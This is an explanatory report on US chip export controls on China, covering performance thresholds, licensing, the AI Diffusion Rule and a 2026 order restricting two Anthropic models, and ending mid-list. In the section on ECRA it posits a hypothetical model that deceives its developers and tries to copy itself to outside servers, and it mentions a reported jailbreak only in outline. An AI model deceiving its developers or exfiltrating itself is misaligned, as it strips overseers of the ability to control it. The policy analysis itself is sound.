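# US chip export controls on China as tools for AI safety

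## What the controls are and why some people count them as AI safety

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government licence before they sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment Chinese firms would need to make their own. These rules are export controls, which require a seller to get permission before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or passing them to a foreign person. The Biden and Trump administrations have both rewritten the chip controls and presented them as a matter of national security. Deciding who gets the chips also gives a government some influence over how AI develops, and some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI support the controls because they think that influence could one day be used to make AI safer.

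### Why chips

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems perform. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed to render images. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, requires an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Once the model is in use, every answer requires more. People in the field call the computing power for both stages compute.

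Developers buy so many chips because more compute has reliably produced better systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that a model's basic error rate falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as its developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). It also reports that the compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which explains a factor of less than a hundred. Most of the rest came from companies spending more on larger clusters. At the start of 2024, a large AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, then a leading chip from the American designer Nvidia, drew more than 25 megawatts, excluding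 cooling.

A facility that uses that much electricity is hard to hide. Its chips are physical objects, so governments can stop shipments of them, count them and rate their speed. Chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light) each depend on a handful of companies. A stage with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint. Ideas and code have none of these properties. Anyone who has a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can make another at almost no cost.

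Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chip controls have limits. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute. Chip controls therefore mainly affect the largest general systems, and they become less effective over time at restricting any fixed level of capability.

### What the US government says the controls are for

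The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that ECRA lets it list controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed exports. It may also issue a final rule without first seeking public comment, so a new control can take effect the day it is published. Some controls also cover goods made abroad, such as the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if it was made using American technology or equipment.

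The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) justified the first rule in the series by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, especially surveillance. It said that advanced chips are used in military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, autonomous weapons, and calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that the Chinese state uses AI tools to monitor its citizens. It also said that China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and defence research, and that sellers often cannot tell which goods will end up in a weapon. BIS therefore covered the whole country, rather than listing only the worst users, and reviewed most licence applications on the presumption that it would refuse them.

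BIS set out these purposes in the rule's background section, where it describes AI as something that makes an adversary stronger. AI safety is not among the purposes, and the section contains nothing about AI systems escaping their developers' control, accidents, or risks from American laboratories.

Later statements described the purpose of the controls slightly differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its October 2023 update as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the target had widened to AI in general. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised that month's rules as an effort to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

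The controls came closest to addressing AI safety in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing to most of the world and, for the first time, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training; whoever has them can run the model.) The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that more capable models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons and mount powerful cyber operations. Many safety researchers count such misuse as part of their subject.

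The AI Diffusion Rule hardly took effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 but announced no change to the older controls on China. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew most of the rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

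Only the security policy survived the change of government, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of the policies' rationales than a natural experiment would provide. The Diffusion Rule also rationed chips to many countries friendly to the United States, and Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry, partners and allies over its impact. Those protests would probably have happened whatever risks BIS had cited.

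The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again framed its two main rules of 2026 in terms of rivalry with China. In January it justified a partial opening to China by the need to keep America's "technological superiority", and it required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from US customers. The November rule addressed rented computing, in which a Chinese company uses chips over a network from someone else's data centre abroad. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to close a way around the existing restrictions. The release uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", but it raises no concern about machines escaping human control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's statement of purpose, which is again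 about foreign actors who might use American computing power to threaten US security.

| In force or announced | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chip purchases and chip manufacture | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Squire Patton Boggs |
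| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: near-worldwide chip licensing, and some model weights | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule; the China controls stay | Mondaq |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China sales of chips up to Nvidia's H200 class | Federal Register |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large capacity to Chinese firms | Morrison Foerster |

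Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "in fits and starts". The January 2026 entry, however, describes a loosening. Until then, licence applications to export H200s to China faced a presumption of refusal.

### The dual-purpose claim

A policy can have effects that its makers never intended, so the official purposes do not settle whether the controls help with safety. The dual-purpose claim is that controls built for rivalry with China will last politically and can be reused for AI safety. It bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

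1. The controls last, because fear of China outlives any one government and a safety regulation might not.
2. They give the United States a lead, because Chinese developers who are short of chips build weaker systems, or build the same systems later.
3. American companies or officials use that lead for caution. They might, for instance, test a model for longer before release.
4. The law, the records and the inspection tools that grow up around the controls can be turned to safety.

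These make two routes to safety. The route through a lead works only if the durability, the lead itself and the caution all hold. If each has, say, a 70 per cent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the whole route has about a one in three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

The route through law and tools is less demanding because it needs no American lead and could survive some loosening of the China rules, since ECRA would remain in force. Sastry and colleagues sketched ways compute could be used for safety, such as an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud companies on very large training runs, or a technical arrangement that requires several parties to consent before a risky run can start. They offered these as illustrations and disagreed about which were desirable. They also argued for governing compute in general, which does not establish that the rules BIS wrote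 to deny chips to China are a good place to start.

History gives some support to the idea that export control law can be adapted to new uses. Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023), a review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, goes back to the Export Control Act of 1949, the first American law of its kind in peacetime. President Truman's officials wanted it partly to fight inflation by keeping steel and farm goods at home, but within two years the United States was using it against the Soviet bloc. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into its most liberal category, and the value of approved licences for exports to China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. A system that takes on new purposes this easily can also drop them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that it will be both adaptable and durable.

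The US government has also already reused export control law to restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the order had ended.

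### Three objections

Critics argue that the controls feed race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to be less careful because each fears the other will develop advanced AI first. Chinese leaders who see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down have a reason to hurry, and American companies can point to China when asked to slow down. If people respond this way, nobody uses the American lead to be more cautious. Sastry and colleagues list heightened geopolitical tension among the drawbacks of restricting access to compute. It is unclear how much of the hurry comes from the controls, since the two countries would compete over AI without them.

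Substitution is a more material worry. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and the money helps China build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues reported that Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained an unexpectedly advanced Chinese-made chip, had heightened this concern. They also reported the counterargument that China had been seeking independence in chips long before October 2022. Both can be true, so the dispute is about how much the controls speed up Chinese production, and whether the chips China loses in the meantime outweigh that gain. Successful substitution would damage both routes to safety, because it would shrink the American lead and the US licensing office could not control chips that Chinese firms design and make with Chinese machines.

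The remaining objection is that BIS built its tools to control who may have chips, whereas a safety regulator would mostly want to know what people are doing with them. Export licences don't limit how many chips American companies run in American data centres, and any safety policy would need to reach those companies too. A scholar at Yale Law School's China centre made a broader version of this objection in *Export Control as National Security Policy*, an exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, arguing that export controls restrict who uses a technology but not its harmful uses. A Harvard researcher added in the same exchange that officials must recognise a danger at least two years ahead if they want other countries to adopt the same control. This delay matters less when the United States acts alone, as it did in October 2022, but it matters a great deal for an agreed slowdown, which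 needs other countries to take part.

### Why the difficulty of alignment matters

People who agree on every fact about the controls can still disagree about their value for safety, because they disagree about alignment difficulty. This is the unsettled question of how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers and society intend.

If alignment turns out to be easy, any competent developer who takes ordinary care will get a system that follows instructions, and the outcome will depend mainly on who gives them. Chip controls would affect the balance of power between the United States and China, and they might keep some dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Whether that is good depends on how each government would behave with powerful AI, and on how much it matters that restricting chips concentrates power in the countries that have them. The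 official purposes of the 2022 rule fit this case well, because anyone who fears that AI will make the Chinese armed forces more effective is assuming that the AI will do what those forces want.

If alignment is hard, an American system could be as dangerous as a Chinese one, so it matters less who builds it first. Misuse is still a problem, but a larger one is that the developer may lose control of the system. A lead then helps only to the extent that people use it for safety work. If the leading company is nine months ahead and needs six extra months to make its next system safe, it can do the work and stay ahead, provided it chooses to accept the delay. If the work would take ten years, no plausible lead is long enough. The only way to get the time is a coordinated slowdown, which is an agreement among rival states or developers to limit the pace of AI development, with ways to check compliance.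 In that case, the controls are useful if they give China a reason to negotiate or give both sides a way to count each other's chips. They do harm if they leave China with its own chip industry and no reason to trust an American proposal.

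## How a chip control is built: thresholds, licences and suppliers

BIS can deny China an AI chip only if it can define which chips count and apply its rules to every company that helps make them. Many of those companies are outside the United States. Nvidia designs its H100 in California, but Taiwanese, Korean, Dutch and Japanese firms help make the chip or the machines that produce it.

### From the design to the finished chip

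| Stage | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
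| Packaging | TSMC, ASE; Amkor | Taiwan; United States |

Engineers lay out a chip's transistors with specialised software, and the two leading suppliers are American. This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some power over chips that no American company designs. A Chinese firm that wants a foreign factory to make its chip has to send the factory its design files. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 chip rule, requires a US licence to send these files out of China if the chip is above the performance threshold, whatever country the factory is in. BIS claims this authority because American software produced the files.

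The factory then prints the design onto silicon. Printing the finest features requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which it has never delivered to China. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips with older machines, at greater cost, so BIS also restricts many less advanced tools. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reports BIS's view that the machines it added in October 2023 are, with limited exceptions, useful only for making logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or chips whose transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Most factories that make older chips for cars and appliances are therefore unaffected. BIS also restricts what buyers do with a tool. An unlisted machine can need a licence if it is going to a plant that makes advanced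 chips, and American engineers can need one to work there.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and a dishonest customer could lie to it about what a chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires a foundry or packaging company that ships an advanced logic chip to treat it as a restricted data-centre chip unless the company can show otherwise, and the customer's word is not enough. The company can rely on a specification from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.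 Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, according to the company's white paper.

High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of chips that sit beside the processor. BIS restricts a stack if its bandwidth, divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, provided that the package's main function is processing. A South Korean supplier therefore needs a licence to sell loose stacks to a Chinese chipmaker, but the same memory could legally reach China inside a processor that fell below the performance thresholds.

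### Reaching suppliers in other countries

American law applies most simply to goods that leave the United States. TSMC's chips leave from Taiwan, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. An official or company lawyer applying it to an AI chip asks three things:

- Did someone make the chip with listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology?
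- Is the chip one of the types that the rule covers?
- Is it going to a country or company that the rule covers?

If the answer to all three is yes, the chip needs a US licence, just as if it were being exported from the United States. The United States used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2023 BIS extended the list of destinations for advanced chips well beyond China. To help companies comply, BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell the next firm in the chain whether a product falls under the rule. It also lists "red flags", signs that should make a company investigate before it ships.

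The rule works because almost every advanced factory uses American tools, and a foreign firm that ignored BIS could lose access to them. Even ASML relies on a subsidiary in San Diego to make its extreme ultraviolet light sources. But US officials have no authority of their own to search a Dutch warehouse or a Korean memory plant. The Dutch and Japanese governments can search sites in their own countries and refuse export licences under their own laws. Both introduced new controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. If either country declined to cooperate, a Chinese factory could buy that country's equivalent of a missing American machine, where one existed. The control would then take a sale from the American supplier without depriving the factory of the equipment.

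Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and memory themselves, so a gap in the controls in either place would give China the finished product without the years of work needed to build a factory. BIS can require TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to comply under the foreign direct product rule, but it depends on local governments to investigate false paperwork and middlemen. Heavy use of the rule also gives foreign companies a reason to buy equipment without American technology, which would slowly weaken the legal basis for the control. China is working on substitutes at each stage, with uneven results.

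### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number that an exporter can calculate before a sale, and its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a package contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result.

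Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The other measure is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area counts only logic dies with transistors that stand up from the surface, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding dies with older, flat transistors.

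The October 2023 rule combines the two measures in two tiers:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the conditions in any one row. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies a third criterion, whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. These controls don't cover gaming chips that score below 4,800. Exporters of gaming chips at or above that score, or of data-centre chips in the lower tier, could use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let them notify BIS instead of applying for a full licence.

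According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, BIS added the lower tier because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

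The H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,832, as calculated below. If a company divided the design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, well under 4,800, but its density would be unchanged, so it would remain in the higher tier. If the company divided it into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583, just below the 1,600 floor. The buyer would then have to make ten small chips do the work of one large one, which would be slower and use more electricity.

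### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the nominal speed. BIS counts only dense calculations, with nothing skipped, so the relevant speed is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result.

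The chip's die measures 814 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100*. Dividing 15,832 by 814 gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H100 is at more than three times both limits that define the higher tier.

Nvidia had already designed one set of chips around the October 2022 rules, which covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In China it sold the H800, a version of the H100 with that data rate reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test and adopted the two measures above, so Nvidia reduced computing speed instead.

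The result was the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If that is the dense figure, the H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just 32 below the 2,400 threshold.

The density calculation uses the area of the whole die, including any part that is switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 uses 78 of the 144 processor blocks on the H100's die, which suggests that Nvidia kept the large die and switched off much of it. At 814 square millimetres, the H20's density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. On a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the same performance would have put the H20 in the lower tier.

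| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area, square millimetres | 814 | 814, if the die is the same |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | A little over 3 | 4.0 |
| Link speed between chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance but more memory bandwidth, which the rule did not measure for processors. Training a model requires heavy arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor substitute for that purpose. But a chip running a finished language model has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each new word or word fragment, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, by the chip research firm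 SemiAnalysis, estimated that the H20 would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at this work. It described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

The gap lasted until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. When a threshold is published, companies know for certain what they may sell, but their engineers can also design chips to stay under it. BIS has had to revise its measures as designs changed, and its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips added a limit on memory bandwidth.

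### Applying for a licence

An exporter first classifies the product by matching its specifications to an entry on the control list. The chips above fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing the most powerful ones fall under 4A090. Some products would also fit other entries, such as those for encryption equipment, so BIS added cross-references to stop exporters from choosing a more lenient category.

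Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the October 2023 rule required licences for these chips across three of them, with exceptions for close partners. An H100 going to a British laboratory needed no licence, while one going to an Emirati company needed a licence that BIS would presumably approve. If the Emirati buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company, BIS would presumably refuse, as it would for a buyer in China. Checking the parent company prevents buyers from using the simplest way around a country rule, opening an office abroad.

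Then the exporter checks the buyer and the use. Exports to foreign organisations on the BIS Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For many of these organisations, even ordinary goods that others in the same country can buy freely need a licence. A committee from several government departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Because the list works by name, a new company with the same owners may escape notice for a while. Exporters must also refuse the sale or seek a licence for certain military and weapons uses, even when the buyer is not on the list.

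If the sale needs a licence, BIS and other departments review the application under a stated policy. This may be a presumption of denial, where the applicant needs a strong case for an exception, or case-by-case review, where officials start without a default answer. Approval can come with conditions on who may use the chips and how the buyer must secure them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how detailed an application can be. A company seeking case-by-case review for a sale to China must supply or certify, among other things:

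- the chip's performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and power consumption, with an independent American laboratory testing samples from every shipment
- how many units the company has shipped to customers in the United States, and evidence that exports to China stay within half of the US total, measured by processing performance
- the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers
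- the names of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, if the buyer rents out computing
- a commitment that a buyer renting out computing will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission

BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely. It also said it would routinely check the certifications.

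### What BIS can learn from the records

BIS can learn from licence files who bought restricted chips abroad, how many, and where the buyer said it would put them. Under the foundry rule, chip designers that lack full approval must also give details to the foundry, which reports them to BIS. For a sale that needs no licence, such as the one to the British laboratory, BIS has much less information, mainly the shipping declaration.

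Few people outside the government can use this information. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for fuller licensing statistics, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law requires it to keep certain business information confidential unless it determines that release is in the national interest. Some congressional committees can obtain the confidential information. A safety agency, or a foreign government checking an agreement, would need a legal way to get the files.

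The records also contain almost nothing about what the chips compute. An applicant may name the company that will use a cluster and state that the use is civilian, but BIS gets no readings from the machines, so it cannot tell from the file whether a customer is training one large model, running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. The commitment on model weights comes closest to covering the computation, but it concerns where a finished model goes and sets no limit on how capable or dangerous the model may be.

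BIS's licence files mostly omit sales inside the United States. The January 2026 policy requires exporters to report how many units of the same chip they have shipped to American customers, so BIS can obtain a total for some products, but that total does not identify the buyers. If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, neither company needs an export licence, so BIS has no licence file recording the buyer, the location or the model the company trains.

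## Using export control law for safety: what the statute allows and the 2026 test

Congress gave BIS power over exports, so anyone who wants to use ECRA for AI safety has to find a power in the statute that fits the problem and a lawful ground for using that power.

A hypothetical case helps separate safety from rivalry. Suppose government testers find that a new American model deceives its developers and tries to copy itself to outside servers. No foreign government has tried to obtain the model and none of its customers looks suspicious, so the danger comes from the model itself.

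### ECRA's powers, tried on a dangerous model

Congress set out the purposes of the controls in a statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811). Officials may restrict exports that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential. They may also restrict exports to further US foreign policy or meet declared US international obligations. Narrower purposes include keeping goods away from weapons programmes, terrorists and people trying to disrupt critical infrastructure such as power grids. Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls*, a note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, that the policy clauses also treat economic strength as part of national security.

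Most of these purposes assume a hostile person or state, so they fit the hypothetical model badly. If the model escaped and damaged a power grid, nobody would have intended the damage. Foreign policy is the most promising ground. If the United States had signed an agreement to keep unsafe models from crossing borders, BIS could enforce the export side of it wherever the danger came from. Without an agreement, an administration could still declare that containing such models was its foreign policy, but that would stretch a clause Congress wrote for other things.

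Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. That phrase doesn't require an enemy, although "essential" fits a technology the country needs better than it fits one the country fears. Officials from several departments are supposed to identify such technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. None of these factors concerns how dangerous the technology is at home. Cremean applied them to AI and concluded that controls on software would mostly do little good and that any new ones should be narrow. Once a technology is identified, section 4817 allows interim controls, including a notice to a single company.

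End-use controls apply even to goods that BIS has not listed, if the exporter knows the buyer will use them for certain purposes. The existing rules cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and military and military-intelligence uses in named countries. They don't cover loss of control over an AI system. But BIS can write new end-use rules, as it did in November 2026 for chips in data centres that rent computing to Chinese firms. It could try to write another for foreign data centres that train very large models without agreed safeguards, and justify it by the risk of weapons or attacks on infrastructure. This would in substance be a safety rule, but it would not apply to data centres in the United States.

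An is-informed letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. Sending a letter is fast, but officials still need a ground for it from elsewhere in the law. For the hypothetical model, they would have to find a foreign risk, such as diversion to a weapons programme.

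The deemed export rule applies export law inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule therefore restricts access by nationality, which has no bearing on a danger from the model itself. BIS could stop a Canadian engineer from handling a model's weights while her American colleague kept running it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

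The last tool is section 4821, which exempts decisions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law governing how federal agencies make rules and how people challenge them. The exemption lets BIS skip public comment and stops companies from using the Act's ordinary route to ask a court to overturn a decision as arbitrary. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but Cremean finds that courts usually defer to the government on exports. The exemption protects decisions made on weak grounds, but it adds no new grounds for acting.

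BIS could perhaps restrict exports of the hypothetical model on foreign policy grounds or as an emerging technology. Its legal case would be stronger if it could name a foreign adversary, so officials worried about the model itself would have a reason to describe the problem as a foreign threat.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest attempt to regulate advanced AI through export law. BIS added the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the control list, but exempted models whose weights had been published. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, puts that threshold at about ten times the scale of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips.

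BIS sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect refusals. Every other country could import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with an extra allowance for companies approved as trusted operators.

Most of the safety provisions were conditions for that approval. CSIS counts nineteen requirements for companies that wanted to build across the middle tier. They covered staff vetting, transport security, record-keeping and the disposal of old chips. The strictest ones protected model weights. Operators had to limit how fast anyone could extract data from the systems holding the weights, and restrict access to the model to a few narrow interfaces. They also had to notify the authorities before training a model above the threshold. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S.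 Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that cloud companies were supposed to ask whether a customer planned to export a model trained on their machines, because they could share liability if the customer broke the rules.

A safety regulator might want several of these measures. The threshold depended on the scale of training, so it could cover a model before anyone knew what the model could do. Notice of a large training run would have given officials information that ordinary licence files leave out. Limits on data flow make weights harder to steal and would also slow a model that tried to send out a copy of itself.

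However, BIS was concerned with theft and smuggling. According to CSIS, the main worry behind the notices was that a foreign subsidiary would train a large model and pass the weights to China. The rule did not require developers to test models for dangerous behaviour or to hold back those that failed. An American company could train a model above the threshold in Texas and sell access to it without a licence for the weights. CSIS also warned that the exemption for published weights gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, whose weights cannot be withdrawn once published.

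Nobody found out how well the conditions worked, because the Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. Some of the security conditions were not due until January 2026. The control on weights stayed in the rulebook, unenforced, for another eighteen months. When BIS removed it, it also removed the rule for weights produced abroad and the approval scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. These were the parts closest to safety. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster, and that reach helped it deny chips.

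### The order of 12 June 2026

While the control on weights went unused, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a public version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra guardrails. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had at first offered it only to selected partners so they could fix important programs.

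At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to access either model. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters account carried by iTnews, gave the legal ground as an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The two accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but left out the facts behind it.

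The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including customers in the United States.

The trigger was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's guardrails. Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the company that found it as Amazon, which also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

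Outside evidence mostly favoured Anthropic on the technical point, but little of it was public. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the questions any defender would ask. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If true, this would bring the facts much closer to the legal ground in the letter. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

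Anthropic's supporters suspected that the June letter was retaliation. In February and March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the administration designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The judge in the separate case about those measures called the government's record for them "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. These facts make the suspicion reasonable but don't prove it, because a different department sent the letter and Amazon's warning gave that department an independent reason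 to act.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The organisations included companies that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to reconsider the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

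Mint, quoting Reuters, gives three undertakings that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic in the final letter:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
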